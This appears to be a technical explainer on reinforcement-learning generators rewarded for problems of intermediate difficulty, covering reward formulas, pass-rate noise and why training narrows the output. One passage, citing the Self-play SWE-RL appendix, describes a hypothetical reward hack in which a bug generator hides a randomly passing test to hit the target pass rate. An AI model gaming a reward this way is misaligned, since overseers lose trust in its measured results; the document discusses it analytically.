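# Loss of easy and hard cases in generators rewarded for intermediate difficulty

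## What is a reward-driven generator, and how is the difficulty of its output measured?

A reward-driven generator is a machine-learning model trained by reinforcement learning to produce problems, game levels or test scenarios. It produces a case, another system attempts it, and the outcome is converted into a numerical reward that changes what the generator produces next. Researchers use these generators to supply language models with training problems and to find situations in which a robot or driving system fails. Designers often set the reward highest for cases on which the attempting system succeeds about half the time, or somewhat less. The generator then tends to produce cases within a narrow range of difficulty, and the very easy and very hard ones disappear.

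### The loop

A generator might write an arithmetic puzzle such as 47 × 86. A second model, the solver, attempts it several times, and the attempts can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. A checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The share of right answers estimates the pass rate, *p*, which is the probability that this solver gets this puzzle right. A formula turns the pass rate into a reward, and a training step makes the generator more likely to write puzzles like those that received high rewards. Usually the solver trains on the puzzles too, so a puzzle's pass rate and reward change during training. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the loop in this form and calls the generator a proposer; other papers call it a challenger, questioner, setter or teacher.

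Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, built nearly this system. They prompted a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for a three-digit arithmetic problem, and had the same model answer each problem four times. With no answer key, they treated the most common answer as correct. The generator received a reward of 1 if the four answers were split, and 0 if all four agreed or all four differed. A pass rate from majority voting measures agreement, so a problem counts as easy if the solver makes the same mistake every time. For one of the later problems, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver's printed answer is 235 instead of about 235.7, because it dropped the fraction from 384 ÷ 104.

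Four attempts also give only a rough measure of difficulty, as would any small number. Even with a perfect checker, a puzzle that the solver gets right 90% of the time gives a mixed result in about a third of sets of four (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), and each mixed result would earn the full reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses eight attempts for mathematics and code tasks and counts a task as useful if one, two or three succeed, which sets its difficulty band. By binomial arithmetic, a task with a true pass rate of one half, well above the band, still lands inside it 36% of the time.

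### How the generator learns

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. Its expected reward is the average of the rewards for those outputs, weighted by their probabilities. If the generator writes easy puzzles with probability 0.4, medium ones with 0.4 and hard ones with 0.2, and only medium ones earn a point, the expected reward is 0.4. Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the expected reward.

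The policy-gradient method does this from samples. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to the product of the direction in parameter space that makes a sampled output more likely and a score for how good that output was. The update makes the output more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score is normally the reward minus a baseline, which is some average of the rewards the model has been earning. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

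Two popular methods take the baseline from the other samples in the same group. Suppose the generator writes four puzzles from one prompt and only the first earns a point. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each puzzle with the mean of the other three, so the first scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the rest score 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO also caps how far a single update can move a probability. If all four puzzles earn the same, every score is zero and the reward teaches nothing. The division in GRPO has a further consequence: rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.49 produce the same scores as rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a tiny edge in reward can push as hard as a large one. (These sums treat a whole puzzle as one action, which is the simplification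 that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, defend for language models.)

Nothing so far asks for variety. Designers have two standard additions that push the other way. The first is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It ties the generator to a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. In the form that Ahmadian and colleagues give, the reward for an output *x* becomes

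r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where π(x) is the probability of *x* under the current generator, π₀(x) its probability under the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a puzzle ten times likelier than it was, the deduction is 2.3β: about a quarter of a point at β = 0.1, and almost nothing at β = 0.001. Wolf and colleagues used 0.1 for mathematics, Chen and colleagues 0.001. Implementations apply the penalty in different places, so the two settings don't compare exactly, but a hundredfold gap is hard to explain away. Many teams that train models to reason now leave the penalty out altogether, according to Lambert. *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its reasoning model, found that it mostly got in the way.

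The second addition is an entropy bonus, equal to λ times the policy's entropy, which is largest when all options are equally likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too large a bonus leaves the policy random, while too small a bonus lets it settle early on a few choices. The right strength is hard to find in practice. *Magistral* reports that the same coefficient made entropy fall on a mathematics dataset and rise sharply on a mixture of mathematics and code.

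For language models, the entropy bonus normally rewards randomness in the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), which need not produce a range of difficulty. For example, a generator that picks evenly among the 810,000 ordered sums of two three-digit numbers has 19.6 bits of entropy, but all its puzzles are about equally hard.

### Training material and tests

What the loss of extreme cases costs depends on what the cases are for.

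A puzzle that the solver always or never solves is nearly useless for training it at that point. The solver often learns by the same group comparison as the generator, so if all its attempts succeed, or all fail, the comparison gives every attempt a score of zero. This is a good reason to favor puzzles of intermediate difficulty, but a puzzle the solver can't solve today may be the right one next month, and old, easy puzzles can keep a skill from fading. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) mixes stored questions from earlier rounds into the solver's training, at a ratio of 0.3, to prevent this fading.

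A task's pass rate also doesn't determine how useful the task is for training. *CompassPlay* kept the rule that a task must be solved sometimes but not always, and replaced the difficulty reward with a measure of whether training on the task would help on a set of reference problems. Compared with the difficulty reward, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding benchmarks and 2.7 on mathematics. The gains are modest, but they suggest that equally hard tasks differ in their value for training.

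In testing, however, a case that the system nearly always fails is useful because it exposes a fault anyone can reproduce, provided that some system could pass it. If a pedestrian steps out one metre in front of a moving car, no software could avoid the collision, so it isn't evidence of a fault. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) apply this condition in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*. They run each case on a set of trained policies and score its difficulty as the share that fail, or zero if they all fail.

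Easy scenarios also matter to a tester, perhaps more than they seem to. If a car handles a scenario 999 times in 1,000, the scenario is trivial by pass rate, and a reward that peaks near a pass rate of one half would give the generator almost nothing for producing it. Eight attempts would have a less than 1% chance of revealing the failure, but it will happen on a real road with enough traffic.

### Relative and absolute difficulty

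One minus the pass rate measures relative difficulty, which is how hard a case is for the current solver. Suppose the solver gets 47 × 86 right in one of eight attempts in week one and in seven of eight in week four. The relative difficulty of the case has dropped from 0.875 to 0.125. Its absolute difficulty has not changed, because that depends only on properties of the case itself, here two two-digit factors and one operation.

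Chen and colleagues report a real instance. On a fixed test set of 4,096 three-digit multiplications, their solver's accuracy went from 79.1% to 94.8% within 100 training steps, so the average relative difficulty of those problems fell from 0.21 to 0.05. (Most of this came from practice as such. With a generator that never updated, accuracy still reached 93.4%.)

Absolute difficulty has to be measured by proxy. In arithmetic, counting digits and operations works reasonably well. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) tested an ensemble of 50 models on such questions and found that more digits or operations made them harder. For programming problems, *UCoder* (2025) computes a complexity score from the number of parameters, the length of the description, algorithmic keywords and constraints. These proxies can be wrong in individual cases. For example, 500 ×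 200 has as many digits as 487 × 263 but is easier, and a simple task can have a long description. The failure share that Betten and colleagues use falls between absolute difficulty and difficulty relative to one solver, since it depends on a whole set of policies and no single policy can change it much.

A reward based on the pass rate controls only how hard problems are for the current solver. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), new solver attempts after each round determine which problems count as medium, and the generator's reward changes accordingly. As the solver improves, the puzzles can get harder in absolute terms while the pass rates stay the same. Chen and colleagues' sample puzzles fit this pattern, with two operations at the start of training, four at step 10 and five at step 20, though three samples are weak evidence. In a run like that, pass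 rates would stay within a steady band, and the loss of simple sums would be visible only in a chart of operation counts.

### Measures of spread

Spread is how widely the cases vary in difficulty, topic or type of failure. The most direct measure is entropy over difficulty levels. If 100 puzzles are sorted into five bins by pass rate and each bin holds 20, the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the maximum. If the bins hold 2, 14, 68, 14 and 2 puzzles after training, the entropy is 1.40 bits, about the same as for 2.6 equally full bins.

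A second measure is the share of cases in the extremes, which falls from 40% to 4% in this example. Both measures are worth reporting because entropy ignores the order of the bins. A set of 100 puzzles has an entropy of 1 bit whether it is split evenly between the two outermost bins or between two neighbouring bins near the middle. Papers may also report a different kind of entropy. *UCoder* gives an average of 3.64 bits, but this is entropy over the tokens in the problem text, not over the difficulty bins.

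The share of problems on the most common topic is a simpler measure. If six of ten word problems are about shopping, the share is 0.6. This number depends on how narrowly someone defines the topics.

Distinct-1, Distinct-3 and Self-BLEU measure how varied the wording is in a collection of texts. Distinct-1, from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Distinct-3 is the same ratio for runs of three words. Self-BLEU, from *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that counts how many of a text's word sequences also occur in reference texts. It scores each text in the collection against all the others and averages the results, so a higher Self-BLEU means more repetition.

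Here are two sets of three puzzles, with sums under 20 as the easy level, two-digit products as medium and three-digit products as hard.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | What is 3 plus 4; What is 47 times 86; What is 738 times 964 | What is 12 plus 7; Add 15 to 4; Mia had 11 coins and found 6 more |
| Distinct-1 (higher is more varied) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU-2 (lower is more varied) | 0.36 | 0.00 |
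| Entropy over three difficulty levels | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |

Set A has 10 different words out of 15, a ratio of 0.67. Self-BLEU-2 measures how many single words and word pairs in each puzzle recur in the others. In Set A's second puzzle, three of the five words and one of the four word pairs recur in the other two puzzles, so its score is the geometric mean of 3/5 and 1/4, which is 0.39. The average for the three puzzles is 0.36. Set B has perfect scores on wording, though all its puzzles are easy sums.

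Wording scores can also mislead on real text, not just on contrived sets like these. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compares two sets of four sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park. Self-BLEU ranks one set as more diverse even though its sentences are near-paraphrases. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in solutions to mathematics problems, where light rewording was enough to make two solutions using the same method score as further apart than two using different methods.

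A generator's output can also score better on measures of varied wording while becoming more concentrated on one topic. In one experiment by Wolf and colleagues, training a code-puzzle generator slightly improved its Self-BLEU and Distinct-3 scores, but the share of its most common topic rose from 29% to 54%.

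## Why do designers reward intermediate difficulty, and where does the reward peak?

Designers usually justify rewarding intermediate difficulty by saying that a solver learns most from problems it sometimes gets right. When a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula for the training update supports this and puts the best pass rate at one half. Yet some of the best-known generators earn the most reward for problems with pass rates well below one half, and at least one earns the most for problems with pass rates well above it.

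### The variance argument

Take a puzzle that the solver gets right with probability *p*. The solver's average reward is then *p*. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and a wrong answer lies p below it, so the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

The training update contains the same factor. Let R be the average direction in parameter space that makes the solver's right answers more likely, and W the corresponding direction for its wrong answers. With the average reward as the baseline, right answers score 1 − p and wrong answers score −p, so the average update is

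p(1 − p)R − (1 − p)pW = p(1 − p)(R − W)

The variance argument leaves out that R − W, the contrast between right and wrong answers, differs from puzzle to puzzle. If it were the same for every puzzle, a puzzle at p = 0.5 would move the solver 2.8 times as far as one at p = 0.9. But when the solver succeeds on a hard puzzle only one time in ten, that success may come from a method it rarely tries, and the contrast could then be large.

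Taking the baseline from a group of G attempts multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, which doesn't change how the update varies with p. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so in a large group the strength of the update becomes √(p(1 − p)). This still peaks at one half but falls more slowly on either side, so a puzzle at p = 0.1 has 60% of the maximum strength instead of 36%. With or without the division, the signal vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. In a small group it often vanishes before that, because every attempt gets the same result. With eight attempts at p = 0.05, about two-thirds of groups contain no success (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

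A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the solver improves. In *D²Evo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,180 mathematics problems by how often their solver got them right. Before training, 1,039 were of medium difficulty. After three rounds, 408 were, and the number of easy ones had risen from 1,087 to 2,276. This is a good argument for training a generator to supply new medium-difficulty problems, because filtering the original set can't replace the ones that have become easy.

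Zhang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Bae and colleagues (2025) in favor of one half. The result is stated as a lower bound, p(1 − p)/(2β²), on the solver's divergence from its starting point if training on a puzzle ran to completion under a KL penalty of strength β. For a pass-or-fail reward, however, this divergence is exactly log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β. The quoted formula approximates it for large β but is not always a lower bound. The exact value peaks at p = 0.42 when β = 1 and at p = 0.10 when β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, training continues until the solver is nearly always right, so the solver changes most on puzzles that it mostly fails at the start. The result therefore supports one half only under a strong penalty, and many teams now use a weak one or none.

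### Earlier versions in robotics

Robotics researchers used the idea before anyone applied it to language models. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a network to propose goals that a simulated robot reached sometimes but not always, which they called goals of intermediate difficulty. In the same year, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues published asymmetric self-play, in which one agent, Alice, carries out a task and a second agent, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice's reward grows with the extra time Bob needs, so it is highest for tasks that are quick for Alice and slow for Bob.

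Alice has to perform the task first, which shows that it is possible. A language model can write a mathematics problem without showing that it has an answer. If the solver fails every time, the problem may be hard, or it may have no answer. Because of this, most of the newer schemes give no reward for problems with a pass rate of zero, so the hardest valid problems go unrewarded along with the invalid ones.

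### The rewards in use

R-Zero, a 2025 system that trains a challenger and a solver from the same base model, has a tent-shaped reward that peaks when half of the solver's responses agree on the most common answer. Li and colleagues give the reward as min(s, 1 − s), where *s* is the share of responses that agree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives it as 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is twice as large but has the same peak at s = 0.5.

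Because *s* measures agreement rather than correctness, the two ends of this scale aren't alike. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that R-Few, a system built on R-Zero's code, computes the reward from eight responses. If all eight differ, *s* is 1/8 and the reward, min(*s*, 1 − *s*), is also 1/8. If all eight agree, the reward is zero. On a true-or-false question *s* can't fall below one half, so a question that the solver nearly always gets wrong has an *s* near 1, just as an easy one does.

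*Absolute Zero* checks answers by running Python code, so it can measure the solver's actual pass rate, s. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) set the generator's reward to 1 − s, or to zero if the solver always or never succeeds. They say that tasks of moderate difficulty, on which the solver occasionally succeeds, earn the most, but the reward is in fact highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve. With their eight attempts per task, a task solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved seven times earns 0.125.

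Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted this reward for a model that plants bugs in real software and then tries to repair them. A bug that fails the validity checks earns −1. A valid bug earns −0.8 if all the repair attempts succeed or all fail, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction that succeed. This is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, with 0.8 subtracted, so the two rank valid cases identically and peak in the same place. The constants matter only for the comparison with invalid bugs. An unsolvable bug scores only slightly better than an invalid one, and both score far worse than a bug that the solver repairs once.

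The same paper considers the form sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, which has the shape of a Beta distribution. It peaks at a/(a + b), so a designer can put the peak anywhere by choosing the two exponents. With a = b = 1 it is the variance, s(1 − s), and with a = 1 and b = 3 it peaks at 0.25.

D²Evo gives the full point to any question with a measured pass rate s between 0.4 and 0.6, so its reward has a flat top instead of a single peak. Below 0.4 the reward is (s/0.4)², so a question with a pass rate of 0.2 earns a quarter of a point. The reward falls in the same way above 0.6.

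Prism, from *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), has the easiest target of the group, with a difficulty score that peaks at a pass rate of 75%. The score is 1 − |s − 0.75|/0.4 when the pass rate s is between 0.5 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere. Prism then multiplies this score by a bonus for rarely visited topics. A problem that the solver gets right 40% of the time gets no reward, even though it is close to ideal by the variance argument.

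The reward in Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Pose Problems*, depends on the problem that the generator starts from. If the solver's pass rate is *a* on the original problem and *s* on the new one, the reward is

1 − |s − (1 − a)| + min(s, 1 − s)

The second term favors new problems of the opposite difficulty from the original, and the last term favors a pass rate of one half. Between those two points, the terms offset each other exactly, so the reward stays at its maximum. If the original problem is easy, with a = 0.9, every new problem with a pass rate from 0.1 to 0.5 earns the maximum of 1.1. If the original is hard, with a = 0.2, the maximum covers pass rates from 0.5 to 0.8. The formula therefore rewards some quite hard or quite easy problems as highly as medium ones, depending on the original problem's difficulty.

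### What a few attempts do to the target

These formulas all use the measured pass rate *s*, which can differ substantially from the true rate *p* when the number of attempts G is small. *Learning to Pose Problems* uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured rate is within √(log(2/δ)/(2G)) of the true rate. At 95% confidence, the margin is ±0.48 for eight attempts, and reducing it to ±0.1 would take 185. This is a worst-case bound, and the typical error is smaller. At p = 0.5 and G = 8, the standard error is 0.18, which is still large compared with a favored band 0.2 wide.

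Over many cases, the generator's training follows the expected reward, which is the average over all the values that *s* might take for a given *p*. For the variance reward, this average is

E[s(1 − s)] = p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G

The noise lowers the curve slightly but leaves the peak at one half. The same is true of any reward that is symmetric about one half and falls off toward both ends. With D²Evo's ten attempts, the noise rounds off the flat top, so the average reward is 0.81 at a true pass rate of 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.4, which is at the edge of the band.

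Absolute Zero's reward behaves differently. Without the exception for unsolved tasks, its average would be 1 − p. The exception takes away a full point whenever all G attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^G. (No correction is necessary when all attempts succeed, because 1 − s is already zero.) The expected reward is therefore

1 − p − (1 − p)^G

Setting the derivative to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the peak is at

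p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1))

With two attempts, the expected reward reduces to p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5. The peak falls to 0.37 with four attempts, 0.26 with eight, 0.17 with sixteen and 0.06 with 64. The penalty for unsolved tasks keeps the generator away from the hardest problems, and more attempts make a hard problem less likely to incur it.

An appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper makes the same argument and puts the best target pass rate "around 0.2" for eight attempts. The exact optimum for that reward is 0.257, but the difference hardly matters because the curve is flat near its top. On Absolute Zero's scale, a true pass rate of 0.2 gives 97% of the maximum reward, and any rate between 0.18 and 0.35 gives at least 95%.

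The table compares all the rewards at eight attempts, whatever number each system actually uses. It counts agreement with the most common answer as correctness.

| Reward | Formula for measured pass rate s | Highest at s = | Best true pass rate with 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | s(1 − s) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| R-Zero | min(s, 1 − s) | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D²Evo | 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, falling as a square outside | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 |
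| Absolute Zero | 1 − s, or 0 if all or none succeed | 1/8 | 0.26 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 1 − 1.8s, or −0.8 if all or none succeed | 1/8 | 0.26 |
| Beta form, a = 1, b = 3 | s(1 − s)³ | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Prism (difficulty part) | 1 − (distance from 0.75)/0.4, or 0 outside 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Wolf and colleagues use a band of one to three successes in eight attempts, which is among the harder targets. A task is most likely to fall within this band when its true pass rate is 0.23, and even then it falls outside about a fifth of the time.

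"Intermediate difficulty" therefore has no fixed meaning across these systems. It depends on the reward formula and, for some formulas, on the number of attempts. If a team using Absolute Zero's reward went from 8 attempts to 64 to get better measurements, it would also unintentionally shift its target to harder problems, from about one success in four to one in sixteen. The variance would fall from 76% of its maximum at the old target to 24% at the new one.

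### Arguments for a harder or an easier target

The variance argument favors p = 0.5, which also wastes the fewest attempts. In groups of eight attempts, fewer than 1% of problems at p = 0.5 give eight identical results, compared with about 9% at Absolute Zero's target of 0.26 and about 10% at Prism's 0.75.

There are two reasons to favor harder problems. First, the variance is the same at pass rates of 0.25 and 0.75, but the solver has three times as much left to learn at 0.25. Multiplying the variance by the room for improvement, 1 − p, gives p(1 − p)², which peaks at one third. Second, the solver improves between measurements. R-Few trains its solver for ten steps on each batch of questions, and the solver's accuracy drops sharply whenever a new batch arrives, as one would expect if it had been getting better at the old one. A question that starts at a pass rate of 0.3 can pass through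 the most useful range during those steps, while one that starts at 0.5 is already leaving it.

In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues add an argument from incentives. Their solver earns 1 for a repair and −1 for a failure, which averages 2s − 1 at solve rate s, so it earns more on easy bugs. The bug-injecting role earns more on hard bugs, until they become unsolvable. Wei and colleagues expect these opposing incentives to push the bugs toward the limit of what the solver can do.

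Mishra chose an easier target, 0.75, because such problems give "more stable gradient signal" than those at 50/50 while still being informative. The variance formula doesn't support this, since it puts the signal at 0.75 a quarter below the maximum. A better reason applies to systems like Prism, which have no answer key and use the solver's majority vote as the label. The vote is more reliable on easier questions. Suppose that a question has only two plausible answers. If the solver picks the right one 75% of the time, a vote over nine attempts is right 95% of the time. If it picks the right one only half the time, the vote is wrong half the time, and the solver then trains on a wrong label. Wrong answers are usually more scattered than this, which makes voting more reliable, and *Learning to Pose Problems* reports a correlation of 0.89 between agreement and accuracy. But the risk of wrong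 labels grows as questions get harder, and Zhang and colleagues give unreliable labels as one reason why adding difficult problems too early hurt D²Evo. When they trained the generator from real problems of random difficulty instead of medium ones, average accuracy on mathematics fell by about two points.

This probably explains much of the disagreement. Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL have the lower targets and can check answers by running code, while R-Zero, D²Evo and Prism aim for one half or higher and rely on votes. A low target is less risky when the rare successes are certain to be real.

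Some objections apply wherever the peak is. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring only the solver's uncertainty. When a model is learning to use image tools, a question it is uncertain about may not need a tool at all. In the Self-play SWE-RL appendix, Wei and colleagues describe a generator that can edit the tests. It could add a test that passes at random with exactly the target probability, and hide it so well that the solver can't find it. Every such bug would earn the highest possible expected reward, but the solver would learn nothing from it. A pass rate of 0.26 can therefore come from a random number instead of a hard problem. They present this as a theoretical strategy, not something they observed.

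The experiments so far suggest that the peak's location affects the solver less than these arguments imply. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at 0.5. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the randomness of the model's outputs hardly changed. They concluded that R-Zero's gains, which came with the same tent-shaped reward, must come more from other parts of that system. The result doesn't support a peak at 0.5, but it is only weak evidence against one because it comes from a single framework with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

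Wei and colleagues went further with Self-play SWE-RL and removed the pass rate from the reward. The generator received 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, and the solver ended up almost as good. They argue that the pass rate, a single noisy number, carries little information about what makes a bug hard, and that problems outside the favored range make training less efficient without harming the solver. If that holds in other systems, a designer could reward a much wider range of difficulty with little harm to the solver.

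## Why does maximising such a reward narrow the output?

Training a generator to maximize any of these rewards narrows its output for two reasons. First, very easy and very hard cases receive almost no reward, so the generator with the highest expected reward never writes them. Second, when several kinds of case receive about the same reward, the usual training step gives the biggest boost to the kind the generator already writes most often, which can remove variety among the remaining cases, for example in their topics. A KL penalty limits both effects, but only slightly at the strengths many teams use.

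### Small differences in reward

Suppose a generator can write puzzles at five levels, with pass rates of 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95. Under the variance reward, p(1 − p), the levels earn 0.0475, 0.1875, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.0475. If the generator writes level *i* with probability πᵢ and that level earns rᵢ, its expected reward is

J = Σ πᵢrᵢ

A generator that uses all five levels equally earns an average reward of 0.144. Moving one percentage point of probability from the hardest level to the middle one adds 0.01 × (0.25 − 0.0475), or about 0.002. Each further point moved adds the same amount, because the formula has no term for variety. The reward is therefore highest, at 0.25, when the generator writes only middle-level puzzles. This excludes even the two neighboring levels, although their puzzles earn three quarters as much as middle-level ones and a designer might well consider them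 good enough.

The reward formula does not distinguish between outputs that earn the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gives the same correct answer and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct ones both reach the maximum. Similarly, a puzzle about shopping and a puzzle about geometry earn the same reward if the solver gets each right half the time. Any mixture of the two topics is optimal, so the training process determines which mixture the generator learns.

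### The probability multiplier

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what the training process does in the simplest possible setting. The model chooses one outcome from a list and receives that outcome's reward. Each outcome has an adjustable number zᵢ, its logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

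πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The analysis then follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps, a process called gradient flow. This removes sampling noise and leaves only the effects of the objective and the softmax.

Raising zᵢ slightly increases πᵢ at a rate of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and reduces every other πₖ at a rate of πᵢπₖ. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

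∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = πᵢaᵢ

where r̄ is the current average reward and aᵢ, the advantage, is the amount by which outcome *i* beats it. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, so it changes at the rate

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢaᵢ − πⱼaⱼ

Each advantage is multiplied by the probability of its outcome because an outcome contributes to the update only when the model produces it. A kind of puzzle that makes up 40% of the output therefore gets twenty times as many updates as one that makes up 2%.

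The multiplier can push a generator away from the best level for a while. Suppose 60% of its puzzles have a pass rate of 0.75 and each of the other levels makes up 10%. The average reward is 0.166, so the advantage is 0.022 for the common level and 0.084 for the middle one. Multiplying each advantage by the level's share of the output shows that the common level's logit rises at 0.013 and the middle level's at 0.008. The common level's logit rises faster despite its lower reward because the generator writes that level six times as often.

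Sinha and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an outcome that is slightly ahead gets a larger update, which raises its probability and makes its next update larger still. They tested the idea on a grid with two end points that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training but soon went almost only to the end point with 35 paths. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would have led there 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains which end point GRPO favoured but not how strongly it did so.

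*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023), an Alignment Forum post, describes the idea earlier. In its example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5, and the baseline is the last reward it received. Each time the model returns to "wedding" after a "party", the advantage is 0.5 and "wedding" gains another half a logit. Over the post's four episodes, the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 88%, and it can keep rising towards 100%. Turner blamed the changing baseline for the collapse in this example, while a commenter called the baseline irrelevant and pointed to too little exploration. Sinha and colleagues' equation uses the exact average as its baseline, and "wedding" still gains without limit, so a changing baseline isn't necessary for the collapse. According to a footnote in the post, Turner later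 became less convinced that this kind of training makes language models repetitive.

### How far the theorem goes

When all the rewards are equal, every advantage in Sinha and colleagues' equation is zero, so the probabilities don't change, however unequal they are. This case contradicts their claim that their argument "does not depend on rewards being unequal".

The claim does hold if two outcomes tie for the best reward and the generator also produces something worse. Suppose that a generator writes shopping puzzles 30% of the time, geometry puzzles 20% of the time, and worthless puzzles the other 50%. Shopping and geometry have the same positive advantage, so their logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, which are in the ratio exp(z₁) to exp(z₂). As a result, exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) stays constant throughout training. This limits how high the geometry logit can rise but doesn't limit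 the shopping logit, so the share of shopping puzzles eventually approaches 100%. The ratio of shopping to geometry puzzles starts at 1.5 to 1. It is 4.3 to 1 by the time worthless puzzles are down to 1.3% of the output, and about 18 to 1 when they are down to 0.05%. The process keeps slowing because the advantage of both topics shrinks as the worthless puzzles disappear.

Their statement that the starting values of πᵢaᵢ determine which outcome wins is wrong in the long run when one outcome has the highest reward. In the example with 60% of puzzles at a pass rate of 0.75, the common level pulls ahead only while there are enough extreme puzzles to keep the average reward low. Once most of the extreme puzzles are gone, the average rises above 0.1875, the common level's reward, so that level's advantage turns negative and the middle level overtakes it. Exact gradient flow ends at the outcome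 with the highest reward, but real training may stop long before that or never sample that outcome.

Their abstract also describes the theorem differently from the equation. It says that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, without mentioning the probabilities. That would be true of a different kind of training, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use as their model. They measure the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the logits, and this removes the multiplier:

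d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − ε log(πᵢ/πⱼ)

Here ε is the strength of an entropy bonus. When ε is zero and two outcomes have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, whatever other outcomes are possible. The objective is expected reward in both cases, so the boost to common outcomes comes from the objective together with the softmax logits. Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it a consequence of the objective itself.

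A language model fits neither equation exactly, because its outputs share parameters, so an update on one puzzle also affects others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect for correct solutions to mathematics problems. Updates that made one solution more likely tended to also raise the probability of others that used the same method. They had little effect on solutions that used other methods, or made them less likely. If puzzles behave similarly, a whole topic could gain or lose probability as a single outcome does in the theorem, even though the generator rarely writes exactly the same puzzle twice.

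### Sampling noise

Real training uses small random samples, which can create an imbalance where none existed. If a generator is equally likely to choose each of four topics, a group of eight puzzles has exactly two on each topic only 3.8% of the time. In every other group, some topic is overrepresented by chance, and if its puzzles have positive advantages, that topic gets the larger update.

Lochab and colleagues show that the lead then tends to grow. For two equally rewarded outputs, the expected change in the log-ratio is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, which is the same multiplier as before. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. Starting from equal probabilities, GRPO ended up with nearly all its probability on one of the three, and which one varied by chance. An output that becomes rare enough also stops appearing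 in the samples. A topic that makes up 1% of the output appears in only 8% of groups of eight, and in the other groups its probability can only fall.

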